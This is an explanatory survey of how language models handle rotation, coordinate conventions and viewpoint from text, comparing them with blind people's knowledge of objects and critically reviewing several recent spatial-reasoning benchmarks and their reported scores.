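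Software adds more operations whose order matters. *Task-Adaptive Grounded 3D-Programmers Using 2D VLMs* (2026) includes a warning, in its instructions for a model that writes three-dimensional scenes, that transforming an object in the wrong order can distort it. For example, if the bracket is turned so that its arms lie along (1, 1) and (1, −1), and everything is then stretched to twice its width in the x direction, the arms end up along (2, 1) and (2, −1), and the right angle between them closes to about 53°. Measuring the bracket would reveal this error, but it would not reveal a reflection, which leaves the distances within an object unchanged.

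### Axes that point different ways

The bracket's coordinates used x for east and z for up, but conventions vary. *SpatialBrain* (2026), a paper on a spatial reasoning system, includes a test question in which the camera's y axis points up and its z axis points backwards. In *Visual Spatial Tuning* (2025), the camera's y axis points down and its z axis points forwards. *IDEAL-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning about room layouts, has z pointing up and y pointing into the room. *MV-STRIDE* (2026) has an example prompt in which z points up and x points forwards. All four sets of axes are right-handed, but the same place has different coordinates in each.

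| Frame | 2 metres ahead | 1 metre up | 1 metre to the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SpatialBrain* question | (0, 0, −2) | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| *Visual Spatial Tuning* camera | (0, 0, 2) | (0, −1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| *IDEAL-Bench* room | (0, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0) |
| *MV-STRIDE* example prompt | (2, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, −1, 0) |

Mixing up two frames produces errors of a recognisable size. The frames in the top two rows differ in the signs of y and z, so converting between them takes a half turn about the x axis. *Geometrically-Constrained Agent for Spatial Reasoning* (2025) applies this conversion before it answers a question about how a camera has turned. Forgetting the conversion gives an orientation that is 180° off, while reversing only one of the two axes gives a mirror image.

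A frame with y up and one with z up are a quarter turn apart. Converting from the frame in the top row of the table to the one in the third row should change (x, y, z) to (x, −z, y). Without the conversion, a program that uses y as the up axis would stand our bracket on end with the countersink facing the viewer. Swapping y and z without the minus sign would produce the mirror image again.

Confusing a turn of the object with a turn of the viewer also causes errors. If the bracket turns clockwise through 90°, the long arm goes from (0, 2) to (2, 0). If the viewer instead turns clockwise from north to east, the unmoved long arm is now on the viewer's left, at (−2, 0). The two answers are 180° apart. Engineers have the same problem with quaternions, sets of four numbers that many robots and aircraft use to record orientation. *Quaternions and Attitude Representation* (2017) compares two common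 conventions, one that converts from the object's frame to that of the surroundings and one that converts the opposite way. Reading a quaternion under the wrong convention reverses the rotation.

Rotating an object in the wrong direction gives an error of twice the angle, which is 90° for a 45° turn, 180° for a quarter turn and zero for a half turn. Forgetting to convert between y-up and z-up frames always gives an error of 90°. The size of the error therefore distinguishes the two mistakes after a quarter turn, but not after a 45° turn, when both errors are 90°.

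Everyday language also has conventions for direction. An English speaker who asks for the screw in front of a ball usually means the one on the near side, as if the ball were facing the speaker, but still uses the speaker's own left and right. Linguists call this a reflected frame. *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (2024) found that most of the models it tested tended to use the reflected frame, as English speakers do, but not consistently. Using this frame for a person facing the speaker, or for anything else with its own front and back that faces the speaker, swaps its left and right, because a facing person's left is on the speaker's right.

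### Four causes and the errors they predict

Models could get rotation questions wrong for at least four reasons, each of which predicts a different pattern of errors.

| Cause | Predicted error | Observation that would single it out |
|---|---|---|
| No anchoring | The whole scene comes out as its mirror image, with everything in it consistent | One known left-hand object corrects all the other answers |
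| Mismatched convention | Answers are off by a regular 90° or 180°, or mirrored | Stating the axes and viewpoint removes the error |
| Lost track of state | Errors become more common as the number of turns grows | Writing down the position after each turn reduces them |
| Habit | The answer gives the usual orientation instead of the described one (a default-orientation error) | Errors cluster on unusual orientations and mostly go one way |

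**No anchoring.** A lack of anchoring can cause errors only where words meet a camera, a robot or a particular machine. A robot with its left and right swapped would pick up the mirror-image bracket every time and reach to the wrong side of the table. On left-or-right questions it would score close to 0%, whether the correct answer was left or right, while guessing would score about 50%. A score near 50% is therefore evidence against a consistent flip. If the same model answers correctly in words but gets mirrored results through the camera, its reasoning is probably sound and only the connection between its words and the camera is wrong. No amount of text alone would fix that connection, but a single labelled photograph from that camera might.

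**Mismatched convention.** An error reported in *SpatialBrain* may come from a mismatched convention. The question asked how a camera had moved between two pictures and stated that y pointed up and z pointed backwards. A direct answer had the camera moving in the negative y direction. When the system reconstructed both camera positions and applied the stated axes, it got (−0.083, +0.509, −1.060), which is mostly forwards and partly up. Moving up would be negative y if y pointed down, which could explain the direct answer. But that answer also had x wrong, and two of the four options contained negative y, so it may have been a bad guess. To tell these apart, one would need many such questions. If the convention is the cause, the errors should change predictably when the axes do. *MV-STRIDE* avoids the problem by describing most camera movements in ordinary words and stating the frame in the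 prompt when precision matters.

**Lost track of state.** A model that gets each turn right 95% of the time, with independent slips, will get all four turns of a sequence right about 81% of the time and all ten turns of a longer one about 60% of the time. Two slips can cancel out, so with four possible headings its accuracy on the final heading would level off near 25% instead of falling to zero. A convention error produces a different pattern. A model that always turns the bracket the wrong way is wrong after one quarter turn, right after two and wrong again after three. Longer sequences also make longer prompts, so a fair test should include some prompts of the same length with only one turn. People lose track in this way too, so these errors are weak evidence about whether a model has a connection to brackets.

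Most descriptions of a countersunk bracket put the countersink on top, where the screwdriver goes. If a question has someone turn the bracket over first, a model that answers from habit may still say the countersink faces up. It would do well on ordinary brackets and badly on overturned ones, even if the arithmetic were equally easy.

Image and video tests show this pattern. *SOMA* (2026) tested 37 models on which hand a person in a video was using. 35 of the 37 were more accurate when the answer was the right hand, and accuracy for the left hand ranged from 9.2% to 80.6%. Consistently swapping left and right would have lowered both scores. In *RotBench* (2025), GPT-4o tended to answer "counter-clockwise", so it recognised only 52 of 300 clockwise rotations of pictures. Guessing would have got about 150 right. Training on images had not removed these biases, and photographs might even strengthen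 some of them, since people usually photograph things the right way up.

An older test, *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), was designed to separate habit from reasoning. It described objects' positions by compass direction and asked models for their coordinates, sometimes on the usual axes, where east is (1, 0), and sometimes on swapped, rotated or scrambled ones. It also asked for the new directions separately, to check that the model had followed the change. A model that passes this check but still places an object to the east at (1, 0) on changed axes is answering from habit. If it fails the check, it may have misread the instruction.

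A wrong answer such as "The short arm points north" might come from a missing minus sign, a reflected frame, or the habit of pairing north with east. Asking for the same quarter turn from a south-west starting position, with the axes stated, would help to tell these causes apart. A reflection would still flip the sign of the signed volume, while a habit would probably shift the answer towards the usual directions.

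## What blind people and text-trained models learn about objects from words

People who have been blind from birth are the closest human comparison for a text-trained model, because they learned much of what they know about how things look from language. Psychologists have asked blind people what animals look like and have had them rotate shapes in their minds. Most comparable studies of language models test knowledge of appearance and other properties, and few test rotation.

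### What blind adults know about animals

*Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) compared 20 adults blind from birth with 20 sighted adults of similar age and education, and with 35 more sighted adults online. Participants worked from the animals' names, in Braille or print. They ranked 13 animals by size and 15 by height, and sorted 30 animals into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. They also picked the odd one out by shape from sets of three animals, and said whether each animal had skin, scales, feathers or fur.

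For the sorting tasks, the researchers counted how often members of a group put each pair of animals in the same pile, then correlated these counts. A correlation of 1 means two sets of piles follow the same pattern, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Sorted by | Blind group with sighted group | One sighted person with sighted group | One blind person with sighted group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
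| Texture | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.12 |

The difference between individual blind and sighted participants was small enough to be chance for shape, but not for texture or colour. Averaged over each group, the size rankings were nearly identical, but individual sighted participants agreed with the online group's ranking 81% of the time, and individual blind participants only 50%. Both groups put elephants and rhinos above bears and cows, but only the sighted group consistently put bears above cows. Words seem to have taught the blind participants the broad size groupings better than the differences within them.

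The result for colour is surprising, because colour is easy to put into words. Sighted participants described their colour piles briefly and in similar words ("white", "black and white"), but their descriptions of shape piles were long and varied. If blind people mainly remembered what others had told them, they should have done best on colour. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that robins are birds can infer that they have wings and feathers, but not what colour they are.

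The blind participants' mistakes fit this explanation. Half of them said hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. When asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich had the most different shape, 65% of sighted participants chose the parrot, but 63% of blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that is not a bird.

Other researchers disagreed about how much blind people can learn from the language of sighted people. Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan proposed that patterns of word use could be a source of visual knowledge. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people’s language is not helpful for blind individuals’ acquisition*, argued that this language does not help blind people learn the typical colours of animals. In a reply, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) suggested that learners get more out of text by drawing inferences across it, for example that bears have fur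 if lions do.

Learners can also reason about manufactured objects from what their makers wanted. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours various artefacts were likely to have, using pairs of similar shape such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual. Both groups gave more colours to the objects whose colours serve a purpose. Sighted participants tended to cite books they owned, while one blind participant explained that fairy-tale books are for children and that colours grab a child's attention.

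The same reasoning would work well for a bracket. Its purpose is to be screwed to something, so it probably has holes, and any countersink is probably on the side where the screwdriver goes. But we can infer only what is usual from an object's purpose and kind. A reader who relies on them will be wrong about a bracket that someone has just turned over, much as the blind participants were wrong about the hippo. People can therefore also make the default-orientation error described in the previous section.

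### Turning shapes by touch

Mental rotation means working out how an object would look or lie after being turned. In the best-known test of it, which Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler published in 1971, people see pictures of two objects made of cubes and decide whether they show the same object from different angles or an object and its mirror image. The question is therefore one of handedness. Khazoum, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments*, summarise the main finding: the average response time rises in proportion to the angle between the two objects. We can write this as

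t = t₀ + θ/v,

where θ is the angle, v is the speed of the imagined turn, and t₀ is the time needed for everything else, such as taking in the shapes and pressing a button. Shepard and Metzler estimated v at about 60° per second, so a difference of 120° would add two seconds to t₀.

Marmor and Zaback (1976), in *Mental Rotation by the Blind*, replaced the pictures with shapes that people explored by hand. They tested people blind from birth, people who had lost their sight at about 15, and blindfolded sighted people. In every group, response time again rose with the angle. People blind from birth mentally turned the shapes most slowly, those who had lost their sight later were faster, and sighted people were fastest. People blind from birth also had a larger t₀, which suggests that they took longer to explore the shapes or choose an answer, whatever the angle. Carpenter and Eisenberg (1978)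 found the same relation between time and angle in another touch experiment. Participants in both experiments reported turning or twisting one shape in their minds until it lined up with the other.

These results show that people who have never seen anything can rotate objects mentally, although sight seems to make it faster and more accurate. They don't show that words are enough, because the participants learned the shapes by touch rather than from descriptions.

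### Where the comparison breaks down

A blind person can pick up a bracket, feel which side the hole widens on, and turn it over, but a text-trained model can't. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* (2025) notes that people usually learn size and shape by sight but can also learn them by touch. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* (2025), researchers asked people to express concepts with silent gestures. Blind participants gestured less often than sighted ones for animals and for objects that people don't handle, but about as often for objects that people do handle.

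Kim and colleagues chose animals partly because few people get to feel a rhino, but their blind participants had other experiences to draw on. As the philosopher John Locke argued, a blind person who hears that something is round can connect the word to round things they have felt. Blind people also have two hands, which give them an example of left and right. A model trained only on text has no such experiences, so it must learn about every object, even brackets and screws, from words alone.

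Models have one large advantage, which is how much they read. Xie and Alanwar estimate that a person takes in between 30 million and 400 million words by age 20, and that a large model's training text contains a thousand to a hundred thousand times more. A model may well have read that hippos are almost hairless far more often than any of Kim's participants had heard it.

We therefore can't infer a model's abilities from what blind people can or can't do. Blind people's success at mental rotation may depend on a lifetime of handling objects, and some of their mistakes about animals may come from hearing too little about them.

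### How closely models' ratings match people's

Several studies have compared models with people by asking both to rate words. The largest, *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), used existing human ratings of about 4,400 English words. In one set, 829 people rated words on scales such as how pleasant they are, how exciting they are, and how easy they are to picture. In the other, 3,500 people rated how much they experience each thing through six senses and through actions of five parts of the body. The researchers gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4, and Google's PaLM and Gemini nearly the same instructions, but asked how much "human beings" experience each thing, because the models kept answering that they had no body.

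The researchers then checked whether each model agreed with individual people about as well as people agreed with one another. Four models and 18 scales made 72 comparisons.

| Scales | Comparisons in which the model matched people | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Not tied to a sense or action | 16 of 28 | 57% |
| Sensory | 4 of 24 | 17% |
| Motor | 2 of 20 | 10% |

All six of the sensory and motor matches came from GPT-4. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), reported plain correlations with the average human ratings. On the scales not tied to a sense or action, the median correlation was 0.64 for GPT-3.5 and 0.77 for GPT-4. On the sensory and motor scales, it was 0.35 for GPT-3.5 and 0.57 for GPT-4.

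Xu and colleagues attribute part of GPT-4's lead to images, because GPT-4 and Gemini had trained on them and GPT-3.5 and PaLM had trained only on text. Consistent with this, the gains were largest on the most visual scales. On the scale for sight, the correlation with people's ratings rose from 0.27 for GPT-3.5 to 0.76 for GPT-4. How visual a scale was explained about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5, but only about 26% in Gemini's gains over PaLM. In the commentary *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) welcome language models as a way to separate what people learn from words from what they learn through the senses.

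OpenAI has not disclosed everything that changed between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Xu and colleagues accept that they could not isolate the effect of the images. They also report that DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as GPT-4, and take this as further evidence that language models in general struggle with sensory and motor features. But DeepSeek-V3 learned only from text, so the result also counts against the images as an explanation, because GPT-4 may not have needed them either.

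Uncertainty about GPT-4's training also complicates the study of colourful artefacts. Hauptman and colleagues asked GPT-4 the same questions as their participants, and its answers had an average correlation of 0.50 with those of individual people, blind or sighted. Blind participants' answers had an average correlation of 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group. Hauptman and colleagues describe GPT-4 as trained exclusively on text, while Xu and colleagues count it among the models trained on images. If Xu and colleagues are right, the colour study gave text-only input to a model that had also been trained on images, and its results do not show what can be learned from text alone.

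A good match on these ratings also means less than it might seem. In *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations* (2025), people blind since early life rated words on the same six senses, and their ratings for sight did not differ from sighted people's. They had learned from others which things people mostly experience by sight. Anyone can learn from conversation that people use their hands with a screwdriver and seldom smell it, without learning which way to turn it.

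Poor matches between model and human ratings are also hard to interpret. According to *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* (2026), Wu and colleagues found that models' sensory and motor ratings improved substantially after further training on some of the human ratings. The models may already have had the information but not expressed it correctly on the scale, or they may have learned it from the human ratings.

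### Tying direction words to a grid

Ratings show whether a model knows which things people see or handle, but not whether it could attach a word like "east" to an actual direction. Patel and Pavlick (2022) tested this in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* with GPT-3 and four smaller GPT-2 models, all trained only on text. Each "world" was a small text grid of zeros with a single 1. A grid with the 1 near the top right corner was labelled "northeast", for example. The models saw 20 labelled grids and then had to label a new one. In a harder version, the examples used only some of the words (say north, east and northeast), and the test used others, such as south and west. For colours, the models saw the three numbers that computers use to specify a colour instead of a grid.

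A model might pass such a test from memory, because the web contains many maps and colour tables in text form. Patel and Pavlick therefore added two controls. They rotated the labels by 90°, 180° or 270°, so that "north" might mean the right-hand side of the grid, with the other compass words moved to match. Remembering that north is at the top would lead to wrong answers, but knowing how the words relate to one another would still help. They also made random worlds by shuffling the labels so that the relations no longer held. A model that relies on the relations should do equally well in the original and rotated worlds, and badly in the random ones.

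| GPT-3's first answer correct | Original | Rotated | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compass words, new grid | 43% | 46% | 18% |
| Compass words missing from the examples | 30% | 29% | 8% |
| Colour words missing from the examples | 23% | 21% | 11% |

GPT-3 shows the expected pattern. The GPT-2 models scored between 10% and 14% on the compass words in the original and rotated worlds, about what random guessing among the eight words would give. GPT-3's scores are low in absolute terms, although it found the missing compass word 60% of the time when allowed three attempts. The scoring was lenient and counted "red" as correct for "deep tuscan red". Stricter scoring lowered the numbers but didn't change the pattern.

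These results support the earlier point that anchoring can take very few examples, but they are weaker evidence about handedness. Once the examples include both north and east, a model can find south and west just by knowing which words are opposites. Patel and Pavlick did not test examples with only north and south, which would also have required the model to know that east lies clockwise from north.

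The word "rotated" can also mislead here. The researchers rotated the labels before the model saw them, and the model had to learn the new arrangement from examples. It never had to work out where something would be after a turn.

### Maps of place names

Around the same time, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for spatial knowledge inside Llama-2, a family of text-trained models from Meta. They gave the models the names of about 40,000 places around the world, recorded the models' internal activity, and trained a probe to predict each place's latitude and longitude. A probe is a small model that extracts a given fact from that activity. For the largest Llama-2, the probe's predictions for places it wasn't trained on had an R² of 0.91, where 1 is perfect. For places within New York City, the R² was only 0.36, probably because many of them are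 obscure.

Gurnee and Tegmark recognized that the probe itself might be learning the geography. If the model recorded only which country each place is in, a probe could learn where the countries are and still score well. They therefore trained probes without any places from one country and tested them on that country. The error was larger, but still much smaller than random guessing would give. The probes tended to put the missing country in the correct position relative to the others, but not at the correct coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model contains the map and the probe learns to convert the model's coordinates into ours. This conversion is another case of anchoring, since it takes information from outside the model to identify which direction in its activity we call north.

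Part of this structure can be found in word use without a large model. *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (Gatti et al., 2022) cites evidence that some properties of geographical maps can be recovered just from which words occur together.

These experiments used models that are now several generations old. More recent work has moved from static labels towards changing situations. *From Text to Space* (2025) looked for spatial models inside LLMs as they navigated a grid world, and the 2025 study of linear spatial world models, described in the previous section, found consistent internal directions for "left", "above" and "in front". Both studies concern arrangements described in a prompt, which makes them closer to the bracket question than a map of cities is. A model can learn the position of Paris once and reuse it, but the direction of a bracket's short arm can change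 when somebody turns the bracket.

### Why knowing an object is different from turning it

An experiment by Khazoum and colleagues suggests what turning an object involves beyond knowing about it. They showed people pairs of cube shapes in virtual reality and let them turn one shape with a thumbstick. They tested 19 people but excluded four for atypical behaviour. The shape disappeared while it was turning, so people couldn't watch until it matched. On average, they made about one turn of roughly 73° and then answered, usually with the shapes within 45° of each other. The researchers suggest that people compare short descriptions of the shapes, something like "up, up, left, forward", and turn a shape only until the descriptions can match.

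Their computer model of the task learned from images and has three parts. One builds a three-dimensional representation that can be rotated, one writes the description, and one determines whether to turn the shape again. The model's performance depended on all three. An accurate description of the shape was not enough without a way to update it after a turn.

The evidence from word ratings, colours and place names suggests that a text-trained model can learn a good deal about the properties a description of an object would include, with the largest gaps in action and touch. It doesn't show whether the model can update those properties when the object moves. A model could match people's ratings of the word "bracket" on every scale and still wrongly answer that the short arm points north after the quarter turn.

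## Text-only tests of rotation and viewpoint

In 2026, three groups tested whether models can update a description after something turns, using only words as input. Their tests mostly turn the observer rather than the objects, as when someone walks round the table while the bracket stays put. Some of the tested models also learned from images, so only the scores of models trained only on text show what text alone can teach.

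Earlier text-only tests were simpler. StepGame (2022) gives the model statements about how neighbouring points on a grid relate to one another, and the model has to combine them to work out how two distant points relate. Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues (2025), in *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?*, adapted classic psychological tests, some of them for text. They drew flat shapes as arrays of characters and asked which of four arrays showed a given shape after a turn. GPT-4o did best of the models at 41.9%, compared with 25% for guessing and 90% for people. People had an advantage because they could see the shape, while the models received a sequence of tokens. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so these scores are now mainly a historical baseline.

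### Walking on a grid

*Grid Spatial Understanding*, by Risham Sidhu and Julia Hockenmaier, describes a walker who starts at (0, 0) facing north and moves "right 2, forward 1". The final position depends on the frame of reference. If directions are fixed, "right" always means east and "forward" always means north, so the walker ends at (2, 1). If directions turn with the walker, the walker faces east after moving right, so "forward" leads one step further east, to (3, 0).

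In one version of the task, models received a path as a list of coordinates and had to write the instructions for it. Each setting had 100 paths of one to four steps, and an answer counted as correct only if every step was right. The prompt included the rule for turning and one worked example. In another version, the model converted a compass route, such as "West 3, East 8", into left, right, forward and back.

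| Share of paths correct | Trained on images? | Fixed directions | Turning directions | Compass route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | No | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Every model except Gemini did worse when directions turned. GPT-4o regained most of its lost performance when the coordinates were removed, so part of its difficulty was combining coordinates with turns. Qwen2.5-72B regained very little, which suggests that it had trouble with the turns themselves.

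Sidhu and Hockenmaier tested the 3.1 preview version of Gemini 3 Pro, which also solved much longer routes, routes with steps of fractional length, and routes with turns that did not line up with the axes. Its perfect score shows that a current model can do these tasks from a description in words, but not that it learned the skill from text, because Google also trains Gemini on images.

Sidhu and Hockenmaier then gave Gemini a harder task. It had to follow a route, pick out two structures from a long list of coloured blocks, and describe where one was relative to the other. It scored 0.62. This number measures overlap between the model's direction words and the correct ones:

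overlap = (words in both answers) ÷ (words in either answer).

If the correct answer is "left, in front, below", a model that answers "left, behind, below" scores 0.5, because the two answers share two of their four distinct terms. Leaving out "in front" would score 0.67. Gemini's average of 0.62 therefore means that its answers were usually more right than wrong. In the paper's printed example, Gemini followed eight moves without error. Its mistakes came from confusing similar shapes, making small errors in relating one structure to another, and mixing up "in front of" and "behind".

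### What happens after the first turn

The paper also gives scores by route length for the reverse task, in which a model reads instructions and works out the final position. There were 25 routes of each length.

| Share of routes correct, turning directions | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 24% | 8% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 56% | 28% | 12% |
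| GPT-4o | 100% | 72% | 68% | 44% |
| A walker who never turns (calculated) | 100% | about 20% | about 0% | about 0% |

The last row shows what a model would score if it made every move correctly but kept using fixed directions. Its first step would always be right, because the walker starts facing north. Its second step would be right only if the first had been "forward", as in roughly one route in five. By the third step it would almost always be wrong.

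Qwen2.5-7B's scores are very close to this, so it seems hardly to have turned. Qwen2.5-72B did turn, but unreliably. If it had a 56% chance of tracking its state correctly at each step after the first, it would get 56%, 31% and 18% of the longer routes right, and its actual scores are only slightly lower. We would expect this steady decline from a model that loses track of state, although with 25 routes per length, a difference of one or two routes means little.

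Longer prompts could also account for some of the decline. Three-dimensional routes help separate the effects of length and turning. They had as many steps as the flat routes but fewer turns, because going up or down doesn't change which way the walker faces. Models generally did better on them, with GPT-4o rising from 0.71 on flat routes to 0.84 and Qwen2.5-72B from 0.49 to 0.75. Turning therefore seems to cause more of the difficulty than length or the extra dimension does.

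The models' written reasoning shows how they went wrong. On a longer route, GPT-4o was facing west and had to go right. It correctly wrote that this meant a quarter turn clockwise, but gave the new heading as east, which is where "right" points on a grid with fixed directions. The correct heading is north, and GPT-4o made the same turn correctly on shorter routes. Other large models worked out the new heading correctly but did not use it, so their next step followed the fixed grid again.

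Habit explains these errors better than forgetting the heading does, since the heading was in the text the model had just written. Coordinates in mathematics textbooks nearly always have x pointing right and y pointing forwards, and the models did best on that arrangement. When Sidhu and Hockenmaier asked where a block was relative to the viewer, Qwen2.5-7B scored an overlap of 77 out of 100 when the viewer faced north and 38 when the viewer faced south.

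The instructions may also have encouraged the error. In everyday English, someone who moves two steps to the right usually sidesteps and keeps facing forwards, which gives the same answers as fixed directions. The prompt ruled out that reading, so the answers were still wrong, but a model that slips back into it may have trouble with an unusual rule rather than with rotation. Replacing "move right 2" with "turn right, then walk 2" would help to tell these explanations apart.

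Most models did better on turns back than on turns left or right. As with Patel and Pavlick's grids, a turn back requires knowing only which directions are opposites, while a quarter turn also requires knowing the clockwise order of the compass directions.

### In front of and behind

Another task put a viewer at the origin, facing north, with a red block 8 steps to the north and a blue block 7 steps to the north and one step lower. Models had to say where the blue block was relative to the red one. The expected answer was "below and in front of", because the blue block is nearer to the viewer, but Llama 3.1 8B answered "below and to the back of". Many models reversed front and back in this way, and for many it was the main source of error. GPT-4o's overlap score was 96 when it described blocks relative to the viewer, but 65.5 when it described them relative to another block. Gemini's score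 fell from 100 to 93.

The expected answer uses the reflected frame that English speakers usually prefer. If we instead treat the red block as facing the same way as the viewer, its front is the far side, and the blue block is behind it. *Towards a Data-Centric Understanding of Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a bowl is in front of a car from one perspective and behind it from another. A model that answers "behind" may therefore have the layout right but be using a different convention from the test.

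This doesn't fully excuse the models. Sidhu and Hockenmaier specified how to answer and gave an example, and models tended to follow neither in these cases. But their scoring penalised a lean towards "behind" more than a lean towards "in front", because "forward" terms made up 17% of the correct answers and "backward" terms only 7%. A simple check would be to ask whether the blue block is nearer to the viewer than the red one. If a model gets that right and still says "behind", its error is in how it uses the word.

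### A person lying on a bed

*SpatialText* (Jiang, Qin and Li, 2026) describes a more revealing mistake in answering which direction is to the left of someone lying on their back with their head to the north.

The answer is east. To see why, imagine the person standing up and facing south, so that their left hand points east. They lean straight back until they are lying down, which brings their head to the north. Their left hand hasn't moved, and it still points east. We can also calculate the answer. For any person, the direction of the left hand is the cross product of the direction from feet to head and the direction the face points. With x east, y north and z up, this gives

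(0, 1, 0) × (0, 0, 1) = (1, 0, 0),

which is east. For someone standing and facing north, the same rule gives (0, 0, 1) × (0, 1, 0) = (−1, 0, 0), which is west.

Jiang and colleagues report that models often answer "west". They think the models pair "left" with "west" because the words go together in text, as they do on a map with north at the top. This would be a default-orientation error. The models might also have overlooked that the person is face up, since "west" is correct for someone lying face down with their head to the north.

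Turning the person around would distinguish between these explanations. If they lie on their back with their head to the south, their left is west. A model that always pairs left with west would be right by luck, while one that treated the person as face down would answer "east". Jiang and colleagues don't report this variation or say how many models made the original mistake or how often.

The mistake appeared when models answered 485 questions about rooms. People had written the room descriptions from photographs of bedrooms, kitchens, classrooms and other rooms. Some descriptions used compass directions, some used an observer's or an object's own left and right, and some mixed the two. Most of the models had between 7 and 14 billion parameters, but the test also included the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2.

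| Accuracy | Compass descriptions | Mixed descriptions | Observer or object descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, all questions | 88.7% | 76.4% | 58.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, change of perspective | 92.6% | 81.0% | No questions |
| Qwen3-8B, all questions | 80.1% | 59.6% | 56.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, change of perspective | 75.9% | 50.8% | No questions |

Jiang and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that current models have "critical failures in egocentric perspective transformation". Only 46 of the 485 questions used descriptions from an observer's or object's point of view, and none of those asked about a change of perspective. DeepSeek-V3.2, which learned only from text, got 92.6% of the perspective questions right for rooms described by compass directions. This is some of the better evidence that text can teach a model to change viewpoint, at least with descriptions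 of that kind.

On simple questions about where things are, with nobody moving, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 89.3% on compass descriptions and 42.9% on observer or object descriptions. This gap is probably real. The second score comes from only 28 questions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to about 61%, but even 61% is well below 89%. Some of the gap may come from ambiguous descriptions, since "to the left of the bed" can mean the bed's own left or the left of someone looking at it. The paper gives no human scores that would show how many of these questions have a clear answer.

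Other claims in the paper also need checking against its tables. The text puts mid-sized models below 40% on changes of perspective, but the table has Gemma 3 12B at 55%, Gemma 2 9B at 60% and Qwen3-8B at 62%. Jiang and colleagues also report a "Paradox of Omniscience", in which models did worse on program-generated scenes when the description was complete than when it left out some relations. They take this as a sign that models can't combine many facts into one map. Four of the seven models in the table showed this pattern in two dimensions, and only two did in three dimensions. Qwen3-8B, Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B did better with complete descriptions in both. The table leaves out DeepSeek-V3.2, the strongest model in the study.

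Jiang and colleagues class Qwen3-8B as a model trained on images, and suggest that comparing it with the others could show whether training on images improves spatial reasoning in text. But Sidhu and Hockenmaier treat Qwen3-32B, a larger model in the same series, as text-only and compare it with a separate vision-language version. If Qwen3-8B was also trained only on text, its fairly good scores are further evidence that a model can learn some spatial reasoning from text alone.

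### A viewpoint test that people failed too

Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, built a larger test called MentalMap. They described 100 simulated houses in eight languages and wrote questions at six levels. The lowest level covers facts stated in the description, such as what is in a room. The fourth tests viewpoint, such as whether the model can tell that a cup on the left of someone facing east is to the north. The fifth covers what has changed after one or more actions. At the sixth, the model must write out the whole scene as a structured list of objects and what contains them.

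DeepSeek-V4-Flash, another text-trained model, scored 89% on facts in English and 26% on viewpoint (26.4% in the paper's tables, but about 23% in its text). It then scored 57% on changes after actions, so the difficulty did not rise steadily from level to level. The other models with scores for both facts and viewpoint showed a similar drop. Pan and colleagues call the drop universal, although they did not test GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on the recall of facts.

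The viewpoint level averages five equally weighted tasks, and scores on them differ widely. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered directly in English, without writing out steps, it averaged 10.2%. It scored 50% on yes/no questions that check a rotation, 1.1% on converting an observer's directions to compass directions, and 0% on a task called "rotation". Those three scores account for the whole average, so it must have scored close to zero on the other two tasks.

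The yes/no questions are a poor measure of spatial ability. Guessing should give about 50%, but Llama 3.1 8B scored 0% in six of the eight languages, and SmolLM2, the smallest model in the study, scored 100% in Arabic and Thai and 0% in English. This could happen if nearly all the questions had the same correct answer and each model tended to repeat one word, or if the scoring program failed to recognise some correct answers. When Pan and colleagues excluded these questions, viewpoint scores were still less than half the fact scores in 69 of 72 combinations of model and language, so the drop doesn't depend on the yes/no questions.

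Writing out steps helped some models and hurt others. It raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's viewpoint average from 10.2% to 42.7%, and Qwen3.5-Flash gained 24 points. We would expect gains that large if the models had been losing track of state. But Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 15 points and Qwen2.5-7B lost 16. When Qwen2.5-7B answered directly, it scored 90% on the yes/no questions, which contributed 18 points to its average. A change in how it answered those questions could alone explain the whole loss.

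Pan and colleagues also gave a sample of the questions to at least three native speakers of each language, who read the descriptions on a screen and typed their answers without taking notes or drawing. They scored about 41% on questions about actions and changes, and 0% on viewpoint questions in all eight languages.

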